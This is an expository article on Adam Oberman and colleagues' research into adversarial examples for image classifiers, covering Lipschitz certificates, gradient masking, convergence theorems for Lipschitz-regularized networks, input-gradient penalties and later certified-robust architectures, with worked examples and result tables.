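# Adam Oberman's research on adversarial robustness and Lipschitz regularization

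## Adversarial examples and the Lipschitz constant

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label such as "stop sign" or "ostrich". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Between 2018 and 2020, Adam Oberman, a mathematician at McGill University in Montréal, worked with several colleagues on classifiers that resist such changes and on ways to measure that resistance. Much of this work relies on the Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes.

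### How small changes fool a classifier

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs in ways that are hard to see and got AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, to label all the pictures they displayed as ostriches. Random noise is far less effective. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, noise that made the digits hardly readable still left about half of the answers correct, while deliberate changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

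Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of a change to an image. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding 0.01 to each of 10,000 pixels gives a change with an ℓ2 norm of 1 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01, while turning one black pixel white gives a change of size 1 in both norms. Neither norm exactly matches what a person would notice. The adversarial distance of an image is the size, in the chosen norm, of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it.

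Most attacks work through the loss, a number that says how wrong the model's output is on one example. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is close to 0 when the model is confident and right, and it grows as that probability falls. Training adjusts the network's internal weights to bring the average loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and asks how the loss responds to the pixels. The answer is the input gradient, a list with one entry per pixel that gives the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel changes. (The letter ℓ does two jobs here: ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are norms, while ℓ(x) is the loss on the image x.)

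Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the input gradient to build a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store, they changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. They explain that tiny changes add up. If a model multiplies n pixel values by weights of average size m and sums the results, shifting each pixel by ε in the worst direction changes the sum by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. A linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error under this attack at ε = 0.25, a much larger change that still leaves the digits legible.

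The right way to measure a gradient depends on how the change to the image is measured. Suppose an image has only two pixels and the gradient of the loss with respect to them is (3, −4). An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 raises the first and lowers the second, which increases the loss by about 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. If the attacker is instead limited to a change of Euclidean length 0.1, the best direction is along the gradient, whose length is 5, and the loss increases by about 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The gradient should therefore be measured in the dual norm, which is the sum of its absolute entries (the ℓ1 norm) for ℓ∞ changes and its Euclidean length for ℓ2 changes.

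One step is a crude attack, because the gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient each time and, whenever a step goes beyond the permitted distance, brings the image back inside. (Its ℓ∞ form is also called iterative FGSM.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test, and they also used it for defense. Adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried with the one-step attack, means training a model on images that have an attack applied to them. Mądry's group wrote it as a contest between two optimizers:

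minimize over the weights: the average over images of [ the maximum of ℓ(x + v) over all changes v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, their best model kept 46% accuracy against a strong PGD attack. They could not prove that PGD finds the true inner maximum, but when they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, the final losses were close together.

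### The smallest change and the largest loss

Adversarial examples can be found by solving either of two different optimization problems. The first is to find the smallest change v such that the model misclassifies x + v. Szegedy and colleagues approximately solved a version of this problem in which the wrong label is chosen in advance. The second, which FGSM and PGD address, is to maximize the loss within a fixed distance ε of x. In *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Finlay and Oberman (2019) use the loss problem as a proxy for the distance problem, which is harder to solve because labels are discrete and so provide no useful gradient.

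They point out that the stand-in can go wrong in two ways. An attack limited to distance ε misses any change that would succeed only at a slightly greater distance. A higher loss also need not mean a wrong label. If the probability of the correct label falls from 99% to 55%, the cross-entropy loss climbs from 0.01 to 0.60, but the model is still right. The two problems also have different kinds of output. Solving the distance problem gives a number for each image, while a loss attack at a fixed ε gives a success or a failure, which researchers then combine into an error rate at that ε.

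In practice nobody solves either problem exactly for a large network, so researchers rely on bounds. An attack that succeeds with a change of size 0.5 shows that the adversarial distance is at most 0.5. A better attack might succeed at 0.35 and reduce that upper bound. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer on the given image. A certificate of 0.3 together with the attack at 0.35 would place the distance between 0.3 and 0.35. Finlay, Pooladian and Oberman (2019) describe the field in these terms in *The LogBarrier Adversarial Attack* and add that provable lower bounds are often pessimistic, with a large gap between them and the best attacks.

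Goodfellow's main complaint in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) is that researchers usually measured vulnerability by running attacks, which give upper bounds on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, while a security guarantee needs a lower bound. A failed attack doesn't provide a lower bound, because a better attack might succeed.

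### A certificate from the Lipschitz constant

The simplest lower bound needs only one fact about the loss, namely how steep it can get. The Lipschitz constant of a function u is the greatest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of different inputs. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, write it as

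Lip(u) = sup ‖u(x) − u(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all x ≠ y

where "sup" means the least upper bound, in effect the maximum. On a region without dents or holes, such as the box of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, this equals the largest size that the gradient reaches anywhere, apart from a negligible set of points where the function has no gradient. The word "anywhere" carries a good deal of weight. The constant covers every possible array of pixels, including the vast majority that look like nothing.

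Suppose now that the loss has Lipschitz constant L. Whatever the change v, the loss cannot rise by more than L times its size:

ℓ(x + v) ≤ ℓ(x) + L‖v‖

Let ℓ0 be a level of loss below which the model is always right. If v does cause a misclassification, the loss at x + v must have reached at least ℓ0, and so ℓ0 ≤ ℓ(x) + L‖v‖. Rearranging gives

‖v‖ ≥ (ℓ0 − ℓ(x)) / L

Any change to the image smaller than the right-hand side does not alter the label. Finlay and Oberman proved this version of the bound, building on earlier ones that used the Lipschitz constant of the network's outputs instead of that of its loss. If the loss on the original image is already above ℓ0, the bound is zero.

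With the cross-entropy loss, for example, the model classifies an input correctly whenever its loss is below ℓ0 = −ln(0.5), or about 0.69, because the correct label then has more than half of the probability. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 91%, its loss is about 0.09 and the gap ℓ0 − ℓ(x) is about 0.6. With L = 2, the adversarial distance is at least 0.6/2 = 0.3. Halving L to 1 would double this guarantee to 0.6, provided that the gap stayed the same.

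The difficulty is in finding L. Multiplying upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of the network's layers gives a safe value, since each layer can stretch a change by at most its own constant. Szegedy and colleagues listed such bounds for the eight main layers of AlexNet, ranging from 2.75 to 11, with a product of roughly 790,000. They noted that large bounds do not show that adversarial examples exist, although small ones rule them out. For deeper networks the product is too large to be useful. In *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) found that it was at least 10¹² on the models they studied and as much as 10²³. With L = 10¹², the certificate in the worked case shrinks to less than a trillionth.

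The alternative is to compute the gradient at many images and take the largest value as L. On a 34-layer network, the same three researchers found maxima below 100 on test images, which gives bounds of a sensible size. But the largest gradient in a sample may be smaller than the largest gradient anywhere, and an L that is too small makes the guarantee too large. Because the true L is unknown, the formula gives an estimated bound rather than a certificate. Goodfellow had already objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Finlay and Oberman acknowledge this limitation, calling the bounds they compute in practice a heuristic measure of robustness.

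### Gradient masking

Making a model's gradients smaller can leave it no more robust, even though a smaller L seems to improve the certificate. Suppose the loss is the highest output among the wrong labels minus the output for the correct label. It is negative when the model is right and positive when it is wrong, so ℓ0 = 0. An image with a loss of −0.6 has a gap of 0.6, and with L = 2 the certificate is again 0.3. If all of the model's outputs are divided by ten, their order does not change, so every image keeps its label and every adversarial example still works. The gradients are also divided by ten and L falls to 0.2, which taken alone would suggest that the model is ten times as robust. But the gap falls to 0.06, so the certificate is 0.06/0.2, which is still 0.3.

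Finlay and Oberman use this reasoning to explain the weakness of defensive distillation, an early defense that changes the network's "temperature". The temperature is a number that divides the network's outputs before the last step turns them into probabilities. A high temperature pushes all the probabilities toward equality, so the gap between them shrinks along with the gradients. A temperature near zero pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1, so the model's output is nearly constant around most images but changes abruptly at the border between two labels, where the Lipschitz constant grows without limit.

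This kind of failure is called gradient masking. The gradients are small or uninformative, so attacks that rely on them fail even though adversarial examples are still nearby. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and showed a way around the problem. The team trained a substitute network on the labels that the target returned, generated adversarial examples for the substitute, and used them against the target. At all three temperatures tried, distilled MNIST classifiers resisted a direct FGSM attack but were fooled by examples from the substitute.

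Goodfellow criticized CLEVER, a score that estimates the Lipschitz constant near an image from randomly sampled gradients. His example is a vulnerable network whose input is first rounded to 255 levels. The output is then constant except for jumps where the rounded input changes, so every sampled gradient is almost certain to be zero. The score therefore treats the network as perfectly robust, even though rounding barely changes what the network does. Replacing the jumps with very steep ramps would make the network Lipschitz, and the samples would still be almost as likely to miss the ramps. This answers the objection that CLEVER was never meant for functions with jumps, which are not Lipschitz.

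Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses without proofs from one leading conference, all of which their designers argued would withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two that did not rely on masking. The paper also lists warning signs of masking, such as a one-step attack that does better than a many-step one, or random search that succeeds where gradients fail. Any defense that penalizes gradients during training, as Oberman's group proposed, needs evidence that its robustness does not come from masking.

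### Oberman's background

Oberman came to neural networks from partial differential equations, where he had already studied the Lipschitz constant. In the Lipschitz extension problem, a function's values are known on part of a region, typically its edge, and the task is to fill in the rest with the smallest possible Lipschitz constant. The best such extensions solve an equation called the infinity Laplacian. Oberman (2005), in *A convergent difference scheme for the infinity Laplacian*, gave a numerical method for computing them that minimizes a discrete Lipschitz constant at every grid point. Oberman (2011), in *Finite Difference Methods for the Infinity Laplace and p-Laplace Equations*, called it the first convergent scheme for that equation but said it was slow on fine grids. His co-authors on the adversarial work were Chris Finlay, Bilal Abbasi and Aram-Alexandre Pooladian, all at McGill,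 and Jeff Calder of the University of Minnesota. According to Mila's profile, *Adam M. Oberman*, he joined McGill from Simon Fraser University in 2012 and is now a full professor there and an associate member of Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute. According to CIFAR's profile, *Adam Oberman*, he has held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair since 2020, directs the Applied Mathematics Laboratory at the Centre de Recherches Mathématiques, and does research that includes AI safety.

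## Lipschitz regularization and the proof of generalization

Lipschitz extension matches the given values exactly. Training data need a looser fit, because some labels may be wrong and an exact match would reproduce the errors. In *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Converge and Generalize* (2018), Oberman and Calder instead trained networks to minimize the average loss plus a penalty proportional to the Lipschitz constant. Adding a penalty that favors smoother or simpler functions is called regularization. They proved that as the amount of data grows, the learned function approaches the true label function if the labels are correct, and a smoothed version if the labels are partly corrupted. Finlay and Abbasi joined them for the 2019 revision, which added a defense against adversarial examples.

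### The objective and its two penalties

In the revised paper, Finlay and colleagues train a classifier u on n images x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ by minimizing

Jₙ[u] = (1/n) Σ ℓ(u(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ε TV(u) + λ Lip(u)

The first term is the ordinary training loss. TV(u), the total variation, is the average size of the gradient of u over all possible inputs, and Lip(u) is the maximum size. ε and λ set the weight of each penalty. The theorems use only the Lipschitz term, while the defense relies mostly on total variation.

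Total variation is a standard tool for removing noise from images, and it turns out to be closely related to adversarial training. Suppose an attacker moves an image x by a small distance ε in a direction d of unit size. To first order, the loss becomes

ℓ(x + εd) = ℓ(x) + ε d·∇ℓ(x) + O(ε²)

where O(ε²) stands for an error that shrinks at least as fast as ε². A one-step attack chooses the d that makes the middle term largest, and that largest value is ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖\*, with the star marking the dual norm. Averaging over the training images gives

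average of ℓ(x + εd) = average of ℓ(x) + ε × average of ‖∇ℓ(x)‖\* + O(ε²)

The left side is what one-step adversarial training minimizes. The right side is the ordinary loss plus a total variation penalty weighted by the strength of the attack. Training on FGSM images penalizes the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and training on Euclidean steps penalizes its ℓ2 norm. The neglected error depends on how much the gradient changes between x and x + εd. It should be small at the ℓ2 distance of 0.01 that the group used in most of its experiments, but the argument does not extend to an attack like PGD that takes many steps over a longer distance.

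In practice the group penalized the gradient of the loss rather than the gradient of u, and measured it only at training images. The total variation term is then the average gradient norm over a batch of images, and the Lipschitz term is the largest gradient norm in the batch.

The minimizer's training loss grows at most linearly with λ, while its Lipschitz constant stays below a fixed number divided by λ.

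### The convergence theorems

Generalization means that performance on training data carries over to new data from the same source. Finlay and colleagues prove something stronger, which is that the learned function itself settles down as n grows. Set ε = 0 and let uₙ be any minimizer of the objective on n images. Let u^λ be a minimizer of the corresponding expression for unlimited data, which has the expected loss on new images in place of the training average:

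J[u] = E[ℓ(u(x), y(x))] + λ Lip(u)

The images are drawn independently from a probability density ρ on a smooth m-dimensional surface M inside the d-dimensional box of all possible images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, but real photographs are assumed to vary in far fewer ways, so m is much smaller than d.

Theorem 4.7 requires that ρ stay above some positive value on M, and that the loss be Lipschitz and strictly convex in the prediction. Then, with probability one,

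uₙ → u^λ uniformly on M as n → ∞

"Uniformly" means that the largest gap between the two functions anywhere on M shrinks to zero. Theorem 4.8 adds a rate, at the price of requiring strong convexity, which means that the loss curves upward by at least a fixed amount θ in every direction. For any t > 0, with probability at least 1 − 2t^(−m/(m+2)) n^(−(ct−1)),

(θ/2) ∫ ‖uₙ − u^λ‖² ρ dVol ≤ C λ⁻¹ J[u^λ] (t log n / n)^(1/(m+2))

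The integral over M is the mean squared difference between the two functions on new images. The constants C and c depend only on the surface.

The proof begins with a sampling bound. For a single function, the average over n random images is close to the true average, but this must hold for all functions with Lipschitz constant at most L at once, because the function that training will produce isn't known in advance. The proof divides the surface into cells of width h. Within a cell, each function varies by at most about Lh, so if each cell's share of the images roughly matches its probability, the sample average is off by at most a constant times Lh. Smaller cells give a smaller error, but there are about h^(−m) of them and each must still receive enough images. Balancing these two effects gives h = (t log n / n)^(1/(m+2)), which is where the exponent comes from.

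The second step uses the penalty. Since uₙ minimizes the training objective, its objective value is no larger than that of u^λ, which gives a single bound on the Lipschitz constants of all the uₙ. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, any uniformly bounded sequence of functions with a common Lipschitz bound has a uniformly convergent subsequence. The sampling bound shows that the limit minimizes J, and strict convexity shows that all minimizers of J agree on M, so the whole sequence converges to u^λ there. The sampling bound also limits how far J[uₙ] can exceed J[u^λ], and strong convexity turns this into a bound on the squared difference between uₙ and u^λ, which gives the convergence rate.

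The rate is very slow. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 2^(m+2) times as much data, which for m = 20 is about 4 million times. Because the bound is on the squared difference, halving the typical difference itself would take 4^22, or about 18 trillion, times as much. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, m = 20 and t = 1, the factor (t log n / n)^(1/(m+2)) is still 0.68. A harder proof would improve the exponent to 1/m, so that halving the bound would take about 1 million times as much data instead of 4 million. The researchers acknowledge that their rates do not overcome the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in the data needed as the dimension rises.

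### From the theorems to real networks

Finlay and colleagues stress that their rate does not depend on the number of layers, whereas some earlier bounds grow exponentially with depth. Their rate has no depth term because the minimizer uₙ is chosen from all Lipschitz functions, not from networks of a particular shape. Any other method that solved the same minimization problem would have the same rate. A real network can represent only some of these functions, and training may not find the best of them. The theorems therefore explain why a Lipschitz penalty could produce generalization, but do not prove that a given trained network generalizes.

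Cross-entropy does not meet the conditions. With three or more labels it is not even strictly convex, because it depends only on the probability of the correct label and does not change when probability moves from one wrong label to another. It is also not Lipschitz, because its slope grows without limit as the probability of the correct label approaches zero. The group offers a substitute that adds a small constant to every probability and satisfies both conditions. The proof also applies the sampling bound to the loss as a function of the image, which requires that the true label not jump from one class to another along the surface. This holds if the classes lie on separate pieces of M.

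Convergence on the surface M does not directly imply anything about adversarial examples, which may lie off it. Off M, the functions uₙ need not converge and J can have many minimizers. These minimizers all have the same Lipschitz constant, however, so any robustness there comes from the penalty rather than from convergence.

The largest gap between theory and practice is in the Lipschitz constant. Training penalizes the largest gradient in a batch, which held 128 images in the companion paper's experiments. The four researchers warn that even the maximum over all the training data can be "a gross underestimate" of the true constant. On test images, their estimates for the classifier u were usually close to 1 and never above 14, while the product of the layers' bounds was again between 10¹² and 10²³. The true constant lies between the estimates and the product, a range of more than ten orders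 of magnitude.

They find it somewhat encouraging that the CIFAR-10 training set has a Lipschitz constant of 0.364, which is the reciprocal of the smallest ℓ2 distance between two images with different labels. Some function with that constant therefore fits every training label, and it would still classify each training image correctly after any change smaller than 0.5/0.364, or about 1.37. But a given network may not be able to represent that function, and the sampled constant of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 13.7, nearly forty times that of the training set.

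### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The main experiments used a 34-layer ResNeXt network. Finlay and colleagues attacked it in four ways, including PGD and the Boundary attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels, not its gradients. In the table, clean error is the percentage of unaltered test images that the network misclassifies.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean error | Error at ℓ2 distance 0.1 | Median ℓ2 adversarial distance | Error at ℓ∞ distance 8/255 |
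|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 4.07% | 53.98% | 0.09 | 100% |
| One-step adversarial training (FGSM) | 3.87% | 23.26% | 0.19 | 92.74% |
| ℓ2 total variation, ε = 0.01 | 3.58% | 13.54% | 0.30 | 98.34% |
| The same, plus Lipschitz, λ = 0.1 | 4.13% | 12.52% | 0.31 | 98.10% |
| ℓ2 total variation, ε = 0.1, plus Lipschitz, λ = 0.1 | 5.37% | 10.31% | 0.48 | 91.6% |
| ℓ2 total variation, ε = 0.1, plus Lipschitz, λ = 1 | 5.98% | 10.95% | 0.52 | 93.7% |

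The defense works well against small ℓ2 changes and reduces accuracy only slightly. Most of the improvement comes from the total variation term. At ε = 0.01, adding the Lipschitz term reduces the error at distance 0.1 only from 13.54% to 12.52%, and raises the clean error by about half a percentage point. The Lipschitz term makes more difference on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. There it reduces the error from 53.77% to 46.79%, while the clean error rises from 21.57% to 21.73%.

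The regularized network and the PGD-trained network of Mądry's group each do better in the norm they were trained for. The regularized network nearly fails against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, with 91.6% error compared with 54.2% for Mądry's network. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ change of that size can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, far beyond the distances at which the regularized networks do well. Against ℓ2 changes of 100/255, or about 0.39, the regularized network has 37.2% error and Mądry's has roughly 90%. Mądry's network has 12.8% error on clean images.

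Finlay and Oberman later wrote that defenses based on small gradients should be checked for gradient masking in two ways, with attacks that do not use gradients and with tight certificates. The first check supports the 2018 results, because PGD generally found smaller ℓ2 changes than the gradient-free Boundary attack, and masking would tend to produce the opposite. The group had only estimated bounds for the second check.

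The four researchers also propose gradient size as a measure of robustness, but the evidence is mixed. On CIFAR-10, the network with ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.1 had an average gradient about 3.4 times smaller than the undefended network's, and its median adversarial distance was 3.4 times larger. The largest sampled gradient, used to estimate the Lipschitz constant, fell by a factor of 6.4 and so overstated the gain in robustness. The relation fails for a more robust network, trained with ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.1. Its classifier had a higher average gradient than the undefended network (0.47 against 0.37), although its median adversarial distance was five times as large.

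### Detecting attacks from the gradient

An attack that looks for the smallest successful change to an image stops just past the border between two labels, where the classifier's output changes quickly. Finlay and colleagues used this to detect attacks by rejecting any image where the classifier's gradient norm exceeded 2.45. The rule rejected 6% of clean test images, 96% of PGD attacks, and all attacks made with the Boundary method or with Carlini–Wagner, which uses optimization to search for small successful changes.

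They then built a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that also keeps the gradient small, and the rule caught only 22% of those images. Evading it required larger changes, with a median ℓ2 size of 0.81 compared with 0.31 for PGD. The detector therefore makes attacks harder, but the 0.81 comes from one attack, so it is only an upper bound on the change needed. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe a common pattern in which detectors work against known attacks but are less effective against stronger or better-tuned ones.

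### The companion paper and its 11% gain

The companion paper by Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi opens with a larger claim, an 11% improvement over the best earlier ℓ2 result on CIFAR-10. This figure comes from comparing networks without adversarial training at ℓ2 distance 1.5. Finlay and colleagues' network had 78.42% error, and the earlier method, by Haifeng Qian and Mark Wegman, had 89.9%. When both methods used adversarial training, the errors were 78.59% and 79.6%, a gap of about one point.

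Besides its Lipschitz penalty, the 78.42% network had an extra layer just before the final probabilities. This layer applies the function tanh, which flattens out for large positive and negative values, to the outputs. With the penalty but without this layer, the same network had 100% error at distance 1.5. With the layer but no penalty, the error was 87.75%, already below the earlier record. The penalty helped only in combination with tanh. These figures come from PGD, which relies on useful gradients, and tanh can make gradients very small where it flattens out, so the figures alone cannot rule out masking.

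At ℓ∞ distance 8/255, the companion paper's best error was 62.4%, also from a network with the tanh layer. The later four-author paper's results match the companion's rows without tanh, which is why its ℓ∞ errors are much higher. Oberman withdrew a later version of the companion paper from the preprint server arXiv in September 2019. The figures here are from the January 2019 version.

### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

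Researchers have since found ways to avoid estimating the Lipschitz constant. A penalty only encourages a small constant, but a designer can guarantee one by restricting every layer so that it never enlarges a change in its input. One way is to allow only orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input and preserve its length. The product of the layers' constants is then 1, and the bound that was useless at 10¹² can certify robustness. Brau and colleagues give the certified ℓ2 distance as the gap between the two highest scores divided by the product of √2 and the Lipschitz constant. Computing it takes one run of the network. In their example, an ordinary network has a gap of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but a change of about 0.07 can close it, while a network with constant 1 certifies the same image to a distance of about 0.24.

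Researchers report certified accuracy, the percentage of test images that a network both labels correctly and certifies at a given distance. Raising it usually lowers clean accuracy. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) describes one design that reaches 91.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 when tuned for accuracy. When tuned for robustness, it has 64.3% certified accuracy, but its clean accuracy falls to 74%.

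Larger networks and more data have eased this trade-off. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks of up to 2 billion parameters by updating each weight matrix only within the set of orthogonal matrices. With extra images from a generative model, they reached 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with certified accuracy of 81.7% at ℓ2 distance 36/255 (about 0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). The regularized network of 2018 and 2019 kept 62.8% accuracy at 100/255, but only against the attacks that the group tried. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in a thousand classes, Hu and colleagues reached 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. A separate network, trained for distance 1, reached 22.4% certified accuracy at that distance.

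More training data will raise certified accuracy only slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%. They also warn that a certificate depends on the accuracy of the software that computes it. A common routine for finding a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the constant too small and the certified distance too large. Estimating a Lipschitz constant from the largest gradient in a sample causes the same kind of error, usually a much larger one.

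Tighter calculations can help where the layers are not so restricted. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) presents a method that lowers the certified bound on the Lipschitz constant of a CIFAR-10 network from 35.45 to 13.58.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to bound. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so there is no limit to how fast the output can change. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, modified these layers and constrained the weights throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. On a sample of text, the largest internal value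 in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one, which suggests that the model is far less sensitive in practice than the bound allows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified distances comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older type of image classifier.

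## Input-gradient regularization

A Lipschitz constant reflects the loss at its steepest point, but an attacker starts from one image, where the loss may be much flatter. In their 2019 paper on input gradients (journal version 2021), Finlay and Oberman derived a bound from the gradient at that image. They also trained networks with a penalty on the squared input gradient, and reduced the computation it required enough to use it on ImageNet.

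The penalty was nearly thirty years old. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun used it in 1991 to improve generalization, and Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed it in 2018 as a defense against adversarial examples. Its results against attacks had been mixed, and no version had matched adversarial training that used a many-step attack.

### A bound from the local gradient

Close to an image x, the loss is roughly linear, so a change v turns it into about ℓ(x) + v·∇ℓ(x). Finlay and Oberman write ω(ε) for the most by which the true loss can exceed this approximation:

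ω(ε) = sup [ℓ(x + v) − ℓ(x) − v·∇ℓ(x)], over all x and all ‖v‖ ≤ ε

The product v·∇ℓ(x) is at most the size of v times the dual norm of the gradient. For any change of size up to ε, therefore,

ℓ(x + v) ≤ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖\* + ω(ε)

A misclassification requires a loss of at least ℓ0. If the right-hand side is no greater than ℓ0, no change smaller than ε can succeed. Rearranging gives the ω-bound:

(ℓ0 − ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖\* ≥ ε

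Their loss is again the highest wrong output minus the correct one, here in probabilities, so ℓ0 = 0 and the gap ℓ0 − ℓ(x) is never more than 1. Their most strongly regularized CIFAR-10 network had a mean gradient of 0.35 and an estimated ω(0.5) of 0.02. For an image with a gap of 0.6, at an ℓ2 distance of ε = 0.5, the left-hand side is then (0.6 − 0.02)/0.35, or about 1.66, and the image passes easily. The Lipschitz bound, using the network's largest reported gradient of 1.33, would guarantee a distance of only 0.45.

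The undefended network had a mean gradient of 3.05 and an ω(0.5) of 1.80. Because 1.80 is more than the largest possible gap, the left-hand side is negative and every image fails, however small its gradient. A small gradient with a large ω is a sign of gradient masking, and it does not help an image pass the ω-bound as long as the value of ω is correct.

### Why the penalty is squared

Finlay and Oberman replaced the fixed limit of ordinary adversarial training with a cost that grows with the square of the distance, so that attacks just outside the limit still count. The attacker now maximizes

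ℓ(x + v) − ‖v‖²/(2δ)

where a larger δ makes distance cheaper. Let r be the size of the change, g the dual norm of the gradient at x, and C the greatest curvature of the loss. The error of the linear approximation is then at most Cr²/2, and the attacker gets at most

ℓ(x) + gr + Cr²/2 − r²/(2δ)

If δ is less than 1/C, the cost eventually outgrows the other terms, and the expression peaks at r = δg/(1 − δC). Substituting this value gives

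ℓ(x) + (λ/2)g², with λ = δ/(1 − δC)

This is the ordinary loss plus a squared gradient penalty. (The paper prints the curvature error as Cε², without the half, but that would give 1 − 2δC in the denominator. The λ it states is the one derived here.)

Training on this objective minimizes an upper bound on what the attacker can achieve. The formula corresponds to an attack of size λg, which is larger on images where the loss is steeper. A fixed attack size leads instead to the unsquared gradient norm, which is the total variation penalty from the group's earlier work. In practice, the experimenter chooses λ directly and doesn't need to know δ or C.

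The derivation assumes that the loss has finite curvature everywhere. The CIFAR-10 networks in the experiments do not meet this assumption because they used the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero and so has a kink at zero. For these networks, the formula motivates the penalty but does not prove that it limits attacks.

### Training without double backpropagation

Training adjusts the weights by backpropagation, which works backward through the network to find how the loss depends on each weight. A gradient penalty complicates this, because the quantity to differentiate is already a derivative. Drucker and LeCun's solution, double backpropagation, runs one pass to get the input gradient and another through the result of the first. Finlay and Oberman found this too expensive for large networks and estimated the gradient from two values of the loss. For each batch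 of images, their algorithm has these steps:

1. Compute the input gradient of each image and divide it by its length, which leaves a direction d.
2. Treat d as a constant from here on, so that no later step differentiates through it.
3. Move the image a distance h = 0.01 along d and compute the loss there.
4. Estimate the squared gradient as ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x))/h)².
5. Update the weights to reduce the average loss plus λ times the average estimate. (The printed algorithm omits the factor of ½.)

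For example, if the loss rises from 0.090 to 0.095 over the step, the estimated slope is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.25 before weighting. The algorithm needs only ordinary backpropagation, once for the direction and once for the weights. It was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST networks and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. To defend against ℓ∞ changes, the algorithm uses the signs of the gradient's entries, scaled to unit length, as the direction, and so penalizes the gradient's squared ℓ1 norm up to a constant factor.

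The estimate also includes some of the error that ω measures. If the loss is flat at x but rises steeply just beyond it, the difference between the two loss values reflects the rise, while the exact gradient at x does not. The estimate covers only one direction and a distance of 0.01. Even so, ω(0.5) fell from 1.80 to 0.02 in the most strongly regularized network, the same value as with adversarial training at 8/255.

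### Robustness and training time

Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test images per dataset with PGD, Carlini–Wagner, the Boundary attack and their own LogBarrier attack, and kept the smallest successful change to each image. The table gives the ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10. "Bound" is the highest error the ω-bound allows at that distance.

| Training | Clean error | Attacks, 2/255 | Bound, 2/255 | Attacks, 8/255 | Bound, 8/255 | Hours |
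|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 4.36% | 70.82% | 100% | 98.94% | 100% | 2.06 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 16.02% | 53.90% | 100% | 10.82 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 26.59% | 46.02% | 58.32% | 12.10 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45% | 24.92% | 19.40% | 70.41% | 100% | 5.22 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 20.66% | 58.69% | 55.30% | 5.15 |

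The main advantage of the penalty here is speed. The λ = 1 network took less than half as long to train as the network with adversarial training at 2/255, but it did worse on clean images and at both attack distances. Adversarial training at 8/255 reduced the error at that distance by another 8 points but greatly lowered clean accuracy.

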